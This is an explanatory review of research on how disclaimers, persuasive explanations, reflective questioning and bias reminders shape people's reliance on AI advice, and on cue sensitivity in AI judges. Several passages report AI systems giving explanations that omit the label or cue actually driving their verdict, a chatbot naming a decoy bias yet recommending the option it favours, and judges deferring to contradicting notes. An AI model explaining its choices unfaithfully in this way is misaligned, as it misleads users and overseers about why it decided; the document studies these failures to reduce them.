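The support for the title's claim comes mainly from written comments. One participant said that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence. Some people evidently react this way, but a few comments can't show whether they outnumber the people who become more careful. Todkar also suggests that users have learned to overlook banners, since the reported influence of banners on passages about AI was 3.11, compared with 3.12 without a disclaimer, but a difference of 0.01 is meaningless with perhaps 40 ratings of such banners.

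The study varied disclaimers and persuasive cues independently, so it could have tested whether a disclaimer weakens a cue's effect, but Todkar doesn't report that comparison either. The cues had little effect on trust anyway, which averaged 3.90 with them and 3.97 without. Todkar suggests that these educated participants recognised the cues as sales talk. That is plausible, but the study had no group with less education to compare them with.

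Evidence from actual decisions is more encouraging. Bo and colleagues (2025) tested ways to help people rely on language models appropriately, partly using logic questions from a law school admission test. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the study as finding that disclaimers that stayed on the screen tended to improve people's judgment of when to rely on the AI. Other methods reduced overreliance but slowed people down.

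### When the assistant supplies the cue

An assistant can also add its own surface cues by explaining its advice persuasively. Marusich and colleagues had 320 people predict either whether a student would pass a class or whether someone earned more than $108,000 a year. Everyone saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction from GPT-4o, a language model from 2024. Three of the four groups also saw an explanation, which the researchers had asked the model to write in a neutral style for one group, a persuasive style for another, and a style of "propaganda and logical fallacies" for the third. After some practice, participants made 20 predictions and learned after each one whether they were right.

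The model's propaganda-style text described a 28-year-old manager as "wielding her four-year college degree like a sword of triumph". She worked only 28 hours a week, which might suggest a lower income, but the text called this "a strategic choice".

Marusich and colleagues expected more persuasive explanations to make people follow the AI more often and become less accurate, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups (*p* = 0.44). People did follow the AI more often when they saw an explanation, though the increase was significant only for the neutral style (*p* = 0.03). The increase was close to significant for the persuasive style and smaller for propaganda, perhaps because people found the exaggeration unconvincing. Propaganda also slowed people's decisions, even though the timer started only after the whole explanation had appeared.

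People who saw explanations mainly became more willing to follow the model when it was wrong, which would explain why they relied on it more without doing noticeably better. The model was right about 70% of the time, so the gains and losses in accuracy would cancel out if reliance on its wrong predictions rose 2.3 times as much as reliance on its right ones (0.7 ÷ 0.3). The study didn't establish that ratio.

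The neutral explanations may still have been one-sided. The prompt told the model to give its prediction first and then explain it, so even the neutral explanations justified a prediction the model had already made. The neutral explanation for the manager also played down the short working week, on the grounds that executives often receive bonuses and stock options. Toning down an assistant's language would not remove this one-sidedness. An explanation that also gave the strongest fact against the prediction might do more to help people notice when the AI is wrong.

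## AI assistants that question the user's own reasoning

An assistant can ask users for the reasons behind their decision and look for weak points, instead of defending a prediction. This should suit people who accept that biases exist but don't see any in themselves, because the assistant helps them look. But it takes longer than reading a reminder, and could leave users more doubtful without improving their judgment.

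### Advice or questions?

The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a research company that began as a unit of the British government, compared a chatbot that gives advice with one that asks questions. The results, published in *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), cover 3,793 adults in the UK and the US, who took part in August 2025.

One group had no AI. People in the "on request" group could ask Pip, a chatbot based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, for help with each question. People in the "shown" group had to consult Pip before answering. People in the "reflective" group also had to consult Pip first, but BIT had told it to withhold answers and ask open questions, such as "What are we assuming is true here from the start?" This version could also name common decision-making traps, much as a bias reminder does.

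Each scenario tested one bias by changing a detail for half the participants:

- Sunk costs (money already spent): a club has booked a hotel room for a meeting and has paid either the full $300 or a $30 deposit, neither refundable. A library then offers a better room for free.
- Outcome bias (judging a decision by how it turned out): a taxi driver takes a route that makes 11% of drivers late instead of one that makes 15% late. The passenger either catches or misses the flight, and the driver must choose a route for the next trip.
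- Anchoring: participants say whether the number of babies born in the US each day is above or below a random number, either 100 or 50,000, and then estimate it.
- Decoy effect: a magazine costs $59 online or $125 for print and online together. Half the participants also see a decoy, print alone for $125.

The table shows the changed detail's effects on people's answers, which were calculated from BIT's regression results. Asterisks mark significant differences from the group without AI.

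| Effect of the changed detail | No AI | On request | Shown | Reflective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs: more people kept the hotel room after paying $300 (points) | 29 | 23 | 16* | 24 |
| Outcome bias: more people chose the worse route after a missed flight (points) | 32 | 26 | 10* | 25 |
| Anchoring: rise in the median estimate with the high number | 23,600 | 9,600* | 800* | 19,600 |
| Decoy effect: fewer people chose the cheap subscription (points) | 10 | 18* | 30* | 17 |

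Pip's direct advice greatly reduced three of the biases but tripled the fourth, the decoy effect. Its questions did not significantly change any of the four.

### Less bias, more mistakes

Two of the scenarios have a right answer. The library room is better whatever the club has already paid, and one missed flight says almost nothing about a route when the driver has accurate figures for both. A rough calculation from the same regressions gives the share of people who chose correctly. (The regression table seems to label the two taxi journeys the wrong way round, so the figures follow BIT's written results.)

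| Correct choices | No AI | On request | Shown | Reflective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library room | 63% | 64% | 76% | 59% |
| Better route | 51% | 55% | 75% | 47% |

Both biases appeared slightly weaker in the reflective group than in the group without AI, but accuracy was about 4 points lower. After a journey that went well, 41% of the reflective group chose the worse route for the next trip, compared with 33% of people without AI. After a missed flight, about 65% of each group chose the worse route. The gap between the two versions was therefore smaller in the reflective group because more people chose wrongly after the good journey. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they show how a cue's measured effect can shrink even as decisions get worse.

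The reflective questions had one significant effect, in an extra scenario about a runaway train. Without AI, about 85% of people approved of diverting the train so that it killed one person instead of five, but approval was 71 percentage points lower for pushing a man in front of it to save the five. The reflective questions reduced this difference to 56 points. People's answers became more consistent, but philosophers disagree about whether the two cases should get the same answer.

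Pip probably reduced anchoring mostly by giving people the answer, rather than by helping them resist the anchors. The true number of births is about 9,900 a day, and the median estimates in the shown group were about 8,800 and 9,700, so most people seem to have taken the figure from Pip. An assistant couldn't help in the same way with a bank complaint, because it can't look up whether the complaint is valid.

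The decoy result is more worrying because it shows that an assistant can name a bias and still recommend the option the bias favours. In tests of the chatbot, Pip could identify the decoy, explain that it pushes people towards the more expensive bundle, and then recommend the bundle as "the most logical choice". When there was no decoy, it could wrongly identify the bundle's price as an anchor and steer people to the cheap option. The scenario has no right answer, since some readers want a printed magazine. Without AI, the decoy didn't make the bundle more popular, and the 10 points in the table came from people who chose the decoy itself.

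*Behavioral Economics of AI*, a working paper on biases in language models, finds that advanced models often answer questions about beliefs rationally, but their answers become more human-like on questions of preference. That would fit Pip's good advice on births and poor advice on magazines. It fits less well with the meeting room, which Pip handled well even though it was also partly a matter of preference.

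Direct advice can improve or worsen decisions, depending on the adviser. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, had people choose between two index funds, one strictly better than the other. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of correct choices by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund cut it by almost 30. The risk of bad advice is the main argument for an assistant that asks questions instead, although Pip's questions didn't improve decisions.

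### After the chatbot was gone

Everyone then answered two similar questions without AI. In one, they chose between gym memberships, with a decoy included for half of them. In the other, they rated how likely they were to see a film with terrible reviews, and half of them had already bought a ticket. The groups did not differ significantly on either question, so there is no sign that Pip's help with sunk costs or its harm with the decoy carried over.

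Some of Vicente and Matute's participants kept making a biased AI's errors after they no longer had its help, but they had seen it make the same error many times. Pip's users had discussed each bias only once, which may be too little to form a good or bad habit.

Uneven dropout also seriously weakens the whole experiment. The share of people who finished was 94% in the group without AI, 83% in the group with Pip on request, 70% in the shown group and 65% in the reflective group. Those who stayed may have been the ones who liked taking advice from a chatbot. BIT calculated that several effects could shrink substantially or reverse if the dropouts had differed from the rest in the way most damaging to the results.

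### Finding the weak step in an argument

*Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making* (Tian, Amin and Yin, 2026) presents AI-Assisted Critical Thinking (AACT), a system that looks for the particular weakness in each user's argument, whereas Pip's reflective questions came from a general list. AACT asks users for a decision, their reasons and their confidence. A statistical model trained on past cases then checks how well those reasons support the decision.

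They tested it on house prices in Ames, Iowa. Users saw eight facts about a house, such as its living area, age and kitchen quality, and predicted whether its sale price had been low (under $100,000), medium or high (over $200,000).

Take an invented house. The user predicts a high price because the house has a large living area and four bedrooms, and is 80% confident. AACT works out how confident its model would be in the same prediction if it knew only those two facts. It fills in the other six with values drawn at random from past sales, does this 5,000 times and averages the results. Suppose this gives 65%. AACT then adds or removes one fact at a time and calculates:

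**change = P(high | changed reasons) − P(high | user's reasons)**

P(high | user's reasons) is the model's probability of a high price given only the facts the user mentioned. AACT treats a change of more than 4 percentage points as worth raising. The conversation might go like this:

1. Without the living area, the model's confidence would fall from 65% to 30%. AACT tells the user that the living area is a good reason.
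2. The user hasn't mentioned the kitchen, which is poor. AACT asks how the user's confidence would change if they took it into account, and the user moves a slider down by 5 points. Only then does AACT reveal that its own confidence would fall by 20 points, to 45%. It adds that, among past sales that match these facts, the share with a high price falls by 25 points. The user adds the kitchen to the list of reasons.
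3. Without the bedrooms, the model's confidence would rise from 45% to 51%, perhaps because more bedrooms in the same space mean smaller rooms. AACT asks the user to reconsider whether the bedrooms support a high price.
4. The kitchen and the age of the house together give a 60% chance of a medium price, well above the one in three expected from guessing. AACT asks how confident the user would be in a medium price on those two facts alone.

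The user can revise their prediction, reasons and confidence along the way. AACT never shows the price the model would predict from all eight facts.

The counterfactuals here keep the facts about the house the same and change only which ones the user relies on. Users don't have to imagine a different house, so they are less likely to treat an invented record as real, as the judges did. But AACT identifies weak steps in the user's reasoning with a model based on past sales. If those sales are a poor guide to the house in question, AACT will label a sound argument as weak.

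A bigger problem for complaints is that AACT checks for unreliable reasons only among those the user gives. A reviewer swayed by a threat to sue would probably cite the deposit slip, not the threat. Whenever a complaint contains a threat, an assistant could ask, "How would your confidence change if you set the threat aside?" Software would first have to turn each complaint into a list of features people can understand, a step Tian and colleagues say AACT needs before it can work with text.

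### Fewer shared errors, more missed answers

Tian and colleagues compared four groups, 402 people in all. One group worked alone, one saw the AI's recommendation with its reasons and confidence, one saw evidence for and against each price category without a recommendation, and one used AACT. Each person with AI help judged five houses alone, then ten with the AI, then five more alone. The AI was right on eight of the ten.

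When the AI was wrong, AACT users gave the same wrong answer 54% of the time, compared with 67% for people who saw the AI's recommendation. But AACT users also gave a different answer more often when the AI was right (28% compared with 20%). Both differences are significant.

Tian and colleagues describe the first difference as a reduction in overreliance, but AACT users never saw the AI's prediction, so when they matched one of its errors, they may have made the same mistake on their own. We would need to know how often people without AI made the same errors to tell whether AACT helped users avoid them or only gave users less to copy.

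The AI was right far more often than it was wrong, so AACT's losses outweigh its gains. Over ten houses, the average AACT user avoided about 0.25 more of the AI's errors than someone who saw recommendations, but missed about 0.63 more of its correct answers. At these rates, AACT would produce more correct decisions only if the AI were wrong more than about 38% of the time. Even that threshold assumes that everyone who avoided the AI's wrong answer chose the right one, although there were three options.

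The accuracy results are consistent with this. People who saw either recommendations or evidence for and against each price were significantly more accurate than people working alone. The accuracy of AACT users did not differ significantly from that of any other group. No kind of help significantly improved people's judgment on the last five houses.

AACT users also reported higher mental demand, rating it 3.89 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.33 for people who saw recommendations and 3.29 for people working alone. Of 102 AACT users, 75 said they would prefer a system that simply shows the AI's prediction, and 22 preferred AACT. Some valued having "agency over my decision", while others found the information confusing or said it made them doubt themselves.

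The reduction in shared errors appeared only among people who knew something about the housing market, were very familiar with AI or had a degree. People very familiar with AI may also have made better decisions with AACT, but the four groups included only 93 of them, and Tian and colleagues tested many subgroups. If the pattern is real, AACT suits experienced reviewers better than new ones, who arguably need the help more.

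### Thinking before seeing the advice

AACT makes users commit to an answer before it comments. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) ran the best-known test of this idea with AI in *To Trust or to Think*. They borrowed the term "cognitive forcing function" from medicine, where it means a step that interrupts quick judgment at the moment of decision, such as a checklist or a diagnostic time-out.

The study's 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a low-carb replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but in a quarter of the meals it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates. Three designs forced people to think. One made them answer before seeing the advice, one made them wait 30 seconds for it, and one showed it only if they clicked a button. Two simpler designs showed the advice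 and explanation immediately, and one of these also displayed the AI's confidence when it was low.

| Picked the right ingredient to replace | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forced to think |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs also cut the share of people who repeated the AI's error at this step from 64% to 48%, but people without AI still did much better on the meals the AI got wrong. Accuracy over all meals barely changed, so the forced groups must have done worse when the AI was right. A rough calculation puts them at about 67% on those meals, compared with 72% for people who saw the advice immediately. AACT showed the same trade-off, but here the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

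Buçinca and colleagues also measured need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs raised the share of people's answers that named both the right ingredient to remove and a correct replacement. This share rose from 2% to 11% among people who scored high on this trait and from 3% to 6% among those who scored low, though the second increase was not significant. Both groups improved by similar amounts (21 and 17 points) on the simpler step of picking the ingredient to remove. Forcing people to pause seems to help most of them catch an obvious error, but working out a better answer may depend more on whether they enjoy the effort.

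None of the three forcing designs was significantly better than the others. The line about the AI's confidence also made no significant difference, which is some evidence against very short notices. But the line gave only a number, with no hint of what the AI might have overlooked.

### Reasons against the AI's answer

An assistant could also challenge users only when they are most likely to accept bad advice. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested this in *Adjust for Trust*, first released in 2025. Members of the public answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and decided whether to change their own. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

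How much people trusted the AI after one problem predicted how they behaved on the next. Doctors who initially disagreed with the AI accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. So when trust was above 8, the assistant added one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong, such as a circumstance that would point to a different illness. This is a form of "considering the opposite", with the AI supplying the counter-arguments.

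When users trusted the AI highly and had initially disagreed with it, these reasons reduced overreliance by 10% to 23% and raised accuracy by 8% to 20%, depending on the task. AACT just made people more sceptical, but these reasons must also have made people reject right advice less often in at least some of the tasks, because the two errors, accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice, fell by more in total than the first did alone. A possible reason is that it is easier to argue convincingly against a wrong answer than a right one.

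Showing the reasons every time worked less well. On science questions with an overconfident AI, highly trusting users did worse with it than with no intervention, perhaps because people stop reading a warning that always appears.

In a further test with a real language model, Llama 3.1, the assistant gave reasons against its answer when users' trust was high and reasons for it when their trust was low. Overreliance fell from 56% to 42% when trust was high, and the share of correct advice that users rejected fell from 65% to 44% when trust was low.

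These results are promising, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Each group had only 20 or 30 people. The comparison also covers only moments of high trust, and the intervention can change when those moments occur. A user who has read several reasons to doubt the AI may no longer trust it enough to be included, which leaves a different mix of people and problems in each group. The gains were smaller in a fairer comparison that covered all disagreements with the AI.

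The method would also be hard to use at work, because users must keep reporting their trust. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from the history of each session instead, but their best estimates correlated only at about 0.5 with users' reports. Their participants also learned the correct answer after every problem, whereas a complaint reviewer may never learn it.

### Time and effort compared with a reminder

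None of these experiments included a one-line reminder about a named bias, but we can estimate the difference in time. The earlier example reminder, about last year's threatening complaints, has 20 words and takes about five seconds to read. In BIT's experiment, the median time was 9 minutes 49 seconds in the shown group and 9 minutes 48 seconds in the reflective group, compared with 5 minutes 59 seconds without AI. Pip was available for six questions, so each conversation added roughly 40 seconds.

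| Intervention | Extra time per decision | Extra time for 60 complaints |
|---|---|---|
| One-line reminder | 5 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Forced pause, as in *Adjust for Trust* | 10 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Forced wait, as in *To Trust or to Think* | 30 seconds | 30 minutes |
| Conversation with a chatbot, as in BIT's experiment | 40 seconds | 40 minutes |

The intervention closest to a reminder is a ten-second pause tested by Srinivasan and Thomason. When trust was high, the assistant showed its answer, asked the user to consider it carefully and blocked the final decision for ten seconds. This reduced inappropriate reliance and improved accuracy on science questions. When trust was low, they tried delaying the answer itself for ten seconds while a message said the AI was thinking. This did not help, which suggests that a pause may be useful only when the user has something to think about.

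It isn't clear that the more demanding methods justify the extra effort. Vicente and Matute's one-time warnings cut errors by about 11 percentage points where the AI was wrong, with no visible harm elsewhere. Cognitive forcing reduced the copying of AI errors by 16 points and AACT reduced matching errors by 13, but both seem to have made people worse at using correct advice. The tasks differed too much to rank the methods, and Vicente and Matute's task was unusually easy to check by eye. Still, an organisation has little reason to require a long conversation about every decision before it has tried a short, specific warning.

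An AI assistant could question users only in cases that need it. Tian and colleagues suggest raising only the most serious weakness in an argument and letting confident users skip the rest. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) takes a similar approach to AI-assisted writing, where users question the AI's plan instead of checking everything it writes. A complaints team could show the bias reminder on every complaint that contains a threat, and ask reviewers to explain themselves only when they change their decision after reading the reminder.

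## Reminders and altered texts given to AI judges

An AI assistant is little use as a check on a reviewer if the same cue sways both of them. Suppose each would wrongly uphold 40% of the invalid complaints that contain a threat. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong about 16% of these complaints (0.4 × 0.4), and they will disagree about another 48%, which gives the reviewer a reason to look again. If the threats mislead them about the same complaints, both will be wrong about the same 40%, and no disagreement will prompt the reviewer to look again.

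Altered texts can reveal this problem, and they work better on AI judges than on people. A person who has read one version of a complaint will remember it when judging the other, but a language model can judge each version in a separate session, with no memory of the other. Researchers can also repeat the test thousands of times.

### Flip rate and score difference

Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, tested AI judges that grade customer service calls. Firms grade calls with questions such as "Did the agent greet the customer?", and the grades can affect the agent's pay and promotion. The study covered 18 language models, 3,000 real transcripts and 30 yes/no questions. The researchers changed one feature at a time, such as the agent's name or politeness, and compared the models' answers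 using two measures:

**counterfactual flip rate = pairs with different verdicts ÷ all pairs**

**mean absolute score difference = sum of |score for one version − score for the other| ÷ all pairs**

Here is how they would work for five invented complaints, each scored from 0 to 100 and upheld at 50 or more.

| Complaint | Verdict with threat | Verdict without threat | Score with threat | Score without threat |
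|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Uphold | Uphold | 90 | 80 |
| B | Uphold | Reject | 60 | 40 |
| C | Uphold | Reject | 55 | 45 |
| D | Reject | Uphold | 45 | 55 |
| E | Reject | Reject | 30 | 20 |

The verdict changes for B, C and D, so the flip rate is 60%. The scores differ by 10, 20, 10, 10 and 10 points, an average of 12. The judge upholds three complaints with the threat and two without it, so the cue effect is only 20 percentage points. The flip rate counts all three flips, but in the cue effect D's flip cancels out one of the others because it goes in the opposite direction. A judge can therefore have a high flip rate and no cue effect, for example if its verdicts are erratic.

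The flip rate also puts an upper limit on accuracy. If the threat is irrelevant, the correct verdict is the same for both versions, so whenever the verdict flips, one of the two verdicts is wrong. A judge with a 60% flip rate therefore gets at least 30% of its verdicts wrong. But a low flip rate doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a judge that rejects every complaint never flips.

### What made the verdicts flip

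The table shows average flip rates across the 18 models for some of the features that Mayilvaghanan and colleagues changed.

| What changed | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Notes from the agent's earlier coaching | 16.4% |
| Agent's ethnicity, shown by name and language | 9.7% |
| Description of the customer, such as "VIP" or "angry" | 9.6% |
| Agent's past scores | 9.0% |
| Agent's politeness | 6.9% |
| Agent's ethnicity, shown by name only | 6.0% |
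| Nothing (repeat runs on the same transcript) | 3.8% |

By the reasoning above, the coaching notes imply an error rate of at least 8%. A note such as "needs more empathy" may be weak evidence of how the agent usually behaves, but the judge has the transcript of the call it is grading.

The last row matters because a model can answer the same question differently on different runs, so about half of the flips for politeness might have happened anyway. Even that comparison may overstate the cue's effect, because any change of wording can alter a verdict. *BiAxisBias* (2026) found that 6.3% of models' choices changed at least once when it asked the same question three times, and 10.5% changed when it worded the question three different ways without changing the meaning. A better baseline for a polite rewrite would be a rewrite that is no more polite than the original.

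Average flip rates ranged from 5.4% for Claude 4 Sonnet to 13.0% for Llama 3.2 3B, and larger models generally had lower rates. Claude 4 Sonnet may have had a small advantage because it also checked the altered transcripts and discarded those it classified as changed in meaning. It rejected 20% of the changes to ethnicity and religion, but very few of most other kinds.

A model's accuracy did not reliably predict its consistency. GPT-5 mini and GPT-4o mini answered 81% and 79% of the questions correctly, but their flip rates were 6.3% and 10.9%. The researchers measured accuracy only on the original transcripts, so the results don't show which version of a call the models judged better. Explicit instructions to be fair made the models only modestly more consistent.

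### Public anger and compensation

A cue can also come from outside the case. Xie, He and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety in Judicial AI*, had five language models decide how much employers owed workers in 10,000 Chinese labour disputes, and compared the amounts with the courts' awards. The models decided each case under instructions to follow labour law, and again with figures on public opinion from the video platform Douyin. These included the number of comments on topics such as pay and employers and the share that were negative, but nothing about the worker or employer in the case.

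The table shows the average amounts as multiples of the court's award.

| Model | Without public opinion | With public opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Farui-plus | 1.85 | 3.87 |
| ChatGLM-4-9B | 2.26 | 2.46 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.82 | 2.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.52 | 1.78 |
| DeepSeek V2.5 | 1.40 | 1.48 |

Compensation rose in 42 of the 45 combinations of model and occupational group, so the direction of the effect is fairly clear, but its size is less certain. Most of the increase for Farui-plus came from workers in elementary occupations, such as cleaners and labourers, whose compensation rose from 1.4 to 16.7 times the court's award. Without that group, the model's average would have risen only from about 1.9 to 2.3 times the award.

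Xie and colleagues also report that showing models public opinion figures multiplied their deviation from the courts' awards by an average of 62 to 560, depending on the model. These averages are misleading because a few nearly perfect first answers can make them very large. A model that misses the award by ¥1 without the opinion figures and by ¥500 with them gets a ratio of 500.

The models' awards were already too high on average, so a cue that raised them made them less accurate. If the awards had started out too low, the same cue would have brought them closer to the courts' awards, but only by coincidence.

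The experiment also replaced the original legal context in the prompt (the instructions and material given to the model) with the opinion figures, and losing that context may account for some of the increase. A cleaner test would keep the legal context, add the figures, and include some cases with favourable public opinion.

Xie and colleagues point out that an AI can pick up public sentiment even if nobody gives it figures on public opinion. A judge who has followed the public debate might describe a case to the AI in emotional terms or prefer the answer that matches the public mood.

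### Reasons that leave out the cue

*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) gives good reason to doubt that a reviewer can spot a cue's influence by reading the AI's explanation. The researchers had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose the better of two answers to a question, or of two short stories, and briefly explain the choice. There were 100 pairs of each kind. Each text came with a label indicating who had written it or when, and the researchers swapped the labels while leaving the texts unchanged.

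When the first answer had an "expert" label and the second came from an "unknown source", GPT-4o chose the first 62% of the time. With the labels swapped, it chose the first 44% of the time, a shift of 18 percentage points. Dates had a larger effect. GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when its label said 2025 and the other's said 1950, and 42% of the time when the dates were swapped. Gemini shifted by 16 points in the same test.

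None of the explanations mentioned a label. The models attributed their choices to qualities of the text, such as clarity, fluency or completeness.

With only 100 pairs, some of the smaller shifts, of 3 to 7 points, could be due to chance. The labels can also be informative, since a scientific answer from 1950 may well be out of date. But if the date influenced the verdict for that reason, the explanation should have included it.

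As in Marusich and colleagues' experiment, the prompt had the models give their verdict before their reason, so the explanations may have justified choices they had already made.

If an assistant recommends upholding a bank complaint that contains a threat "because the deposit slip supports the customer", the reviewer can't conclude that the threat had no influence. The explanation is still useful because the reviewer can check its claim about the slip. But to find out whether the threat mattered, someone has to run the complaint through the assistant again without it.

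Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated*, turn this test into a formal standard called cue invariance. For fixed texts, a judge meets the standard if changing the labels changes neither its verdicts nor its explanations. For verdicts, the condition is:

**P(verdict | texts, labels) = P(verdict | texts)**

Tapwal and colleagues showed an AI judge pairs of summaries, one written by a language model and one by older software that extracts sentences. The judge saw no labels, correct labels, swapped labels, or a credible badge that carried no information. In a fifth condition, it saw swapped labels and then the correct ones. They also measured how far an explanation moved towards the label when the verdict stayed the same. Labels and badges substantially influenced the judge.

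Their remedy, called Proof-Before-Preference, changes the order of the work:

1. The judge writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, and cites passages from the source.
2. The system locks the notes so that the judge can't revise them.
3. The judge scores each summary from the notes alone.
4. The scores determine the ranking.

Tapwal and colleagues report that this made judges markedly less sensitive to cues. It should also make the reasons more informative, because the verdict has to follow from them.

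### Less bias or better decisions?

Adding a reminder to the prompt is simpler than changing how the judge works. Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Reading Too Much into Context*, tested two such reminders and found that a smaller cue effect can give a false impression of improvement.

Eight models first made 24 workplace decisions, each between a more and a less cautious option, such as whether to try a procedure on a small scale first. Before some of the decisions, the models read an account of work that had gone badly, with defects or delays, or of work that had gone well. The facts of the decision stayed the same. On average, the models chose the less cautious option 43% of the time with no account, 19% after a bad one and 69% after a good one. Newer models were also affected. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, went from 50% to less than 1% after reading about failures.

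Models received the reminder to remain objective in a different set of decisions, about housing, energy and working arrangements. Before each decision, the model read a real Reddit post in favour of one option or the other. Without the reminder, switching to a post for the opposite side changed the probability of choosing an option by 56 percentage points for housing, 40 for energy and 28 for work. The reminder reduced these differences by roughly 15% to 20%, which still left a difference of about 45 points for housing.

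The other reminder, critical prompting, told models to evaluate what they read critically. Zheng and colleagues tested it on the workplace decisions with five of the models. It cut the effect of bad accounts by about 37%, which looks more impressive. The table shows how often the models chose the less cautious option. The figures for bad accounts are rough calculations from the published results.

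| | No account | After a bad account | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the reminder | 43% | 29% | 14 points |
| With the reminder | 34% | 25% | 9 points |

With the reminder, the models became more cautious even when they had read no account to be critical of. The effect of bad accounts shrank mainly because the figure for no account fell by 9 points, while the figure for bad accounts fell by only about 4. The effect of good accounts was slightly larger with the reminder.

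Zheng and colleagues call this risk "baseline-induced pseudo-robustness", meaning that a model seems to resist a cue better when part of the change is in how it decides without the cue. The objectivity result avoids this problem because it compares two opposing posts directly. With complaints, the problem could arise if a reminder about threats made an assistant stricter with calm customers but hardly changed how it treated threatening ones. The cue effect would fall, mainly because customers who had made no threat were treated worse.

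More caution isn't necessarily worse, but these decisions had no correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether either reminder improved them. Zheng and colleagues recommend testing reminders on tasks with correct answers, with and without the cue. They had two such tasks but did not try the reminders on them.

In one of these tasks, models had to pick the cheapest product that met a list of requirements. Reviews of irrelevant features, such as packaging, more than doubled the probability of choosing the wrong product. Praise for the wrong product raised this probability by 19 percentage points, and criticism raised it by 17. Drawing attention to the product seems to have mattered more than whether the review was favourable. A reminder that repeats a customer's threat to dismiss it might also draw attention to the threat, though the study did not test this.

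More reasoning didn't solve the problem either. When Zheng and colleagues turned on one model's thinking mode, which makes it reason at length before answering, good accounts influenced it more. Its reasoning could describe an account as limited evidence and still use it to justify the decision.

### When a reminder blocks good advice

Brown and colleagues tested a reminder where the correct answers were known. Their AI judges checked whether another AI had completed a task, and could run code or inspect files to find out. Each judge was then shown a note, attributed to an expert, that contradicted the verdict it had reached without the note. In 67% to 75% of the cases where the note changed a verdict by one of the two Claude judges from right to wrong, the judge had investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note.

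In tests on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the judge received a one-line reminder that earlier reviews might be unreliable and that it should reach its own conclusion. With the reminder, the note overturned 5% of right verdicts, down from 18%, but it also corrected only 12% of wrong verdicts, down from 30%.

Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often the judge is right when the note contradicts it. If that share is *a*, the reminder changes accuracy by:

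**0.13*a* − 0.18(1 − *a*)**

This is positive only if *a* is above about 58%. If the notes come from careless reviewers, the judge will usually be right when it disagrees with them, and the reminder helps. If the notes come from experts who are usually right, the reminder does harm.

Notes that asserted a problem influenced the AI judge much more than notes that asked it to check for one. An organisation that passes a reviewer's comments to an AI judge could therefore reword "The deposit arrived late" as "Check whether the deposit arrived before 5 p.m."

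Describing a bias to a model may lead the model to show it. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) gave GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 scientific texts on loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. The models then showed loss aversion, even though the texts described it as a bias, and they showed more of it when the text reported a stronger effect in people. This may partly be because the prompt told them to answer using only the information provided. Still, a model reminded that "reviewers tend to uphold complaints with threats" might do the same. The earlier reminder, that threatening complaints were no more likely to be valid, seems safer.

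### Asking the judge to check itself

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, compared a bias reminder with a method that has the judge review its own verdict. The reminder describes a bias before the judge decides. Self-debiasing takes three steps:

1. The judge chooses between two answers in the usual way.
2. The same model sees the answers again, along with its choice but not its reasoning, and analyses whether a named bias affected the choice.
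3. It decides again in the light of that analysis.

The researchers tested three models on seven biases, with 500 examples of each. Self-debiasing improved the results in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and bias, by up to 15 percentage points. The table shows accuracy for the biases toward longer answers and toward answers with signs of authority, such as invented citations.

| Judge and bias | Usual prompt | Bias reminder | Self-debiasing |
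|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, length | 94.0% | 95.2% | 98.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b, length | 95.0% | 94.4% | 95.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B, length | 76.4% | 75.4% | 91.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, authority | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b, authority | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B, authority | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |

Self-debiasing worked better than the reminder against length bias, but worse against authority bias. Of the 106 authority examples Claude initially got wrong, the reminder fixed 62 and self-debiasing fixed 28. In its self-review, Claude typically recognised that the citation was fake and the claim false, but still concluded that its choice had been unbiased, because the answer was relevant to the question. A reviewer who has already accepted a threatening complaint might defend the decision similarly.

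Yin and colleagues also told Claude that another model had made the choice, to check whether Claude was endorsing the choice because it was its own. This changed accuracy by less than one percentage point for every bias, so Claude showed no sign of a bias blind spot here.

Yin and colleagues' results support their suggestion that the judge hardly needs to be told which bias to look for, but only for some biases. When they asked Claude only about "any systematic bias", accuracy rose by 2 points on the authority examples and 0.8 on length, compared with 5.6 and 4.6 when they named the bias. Describing all seven biases worked about as well as naming the right one for authority, and nearly as well for length. An organisation that doesn't know which cues sway its assistant could therefore start by giving it a list of bias descriptions.

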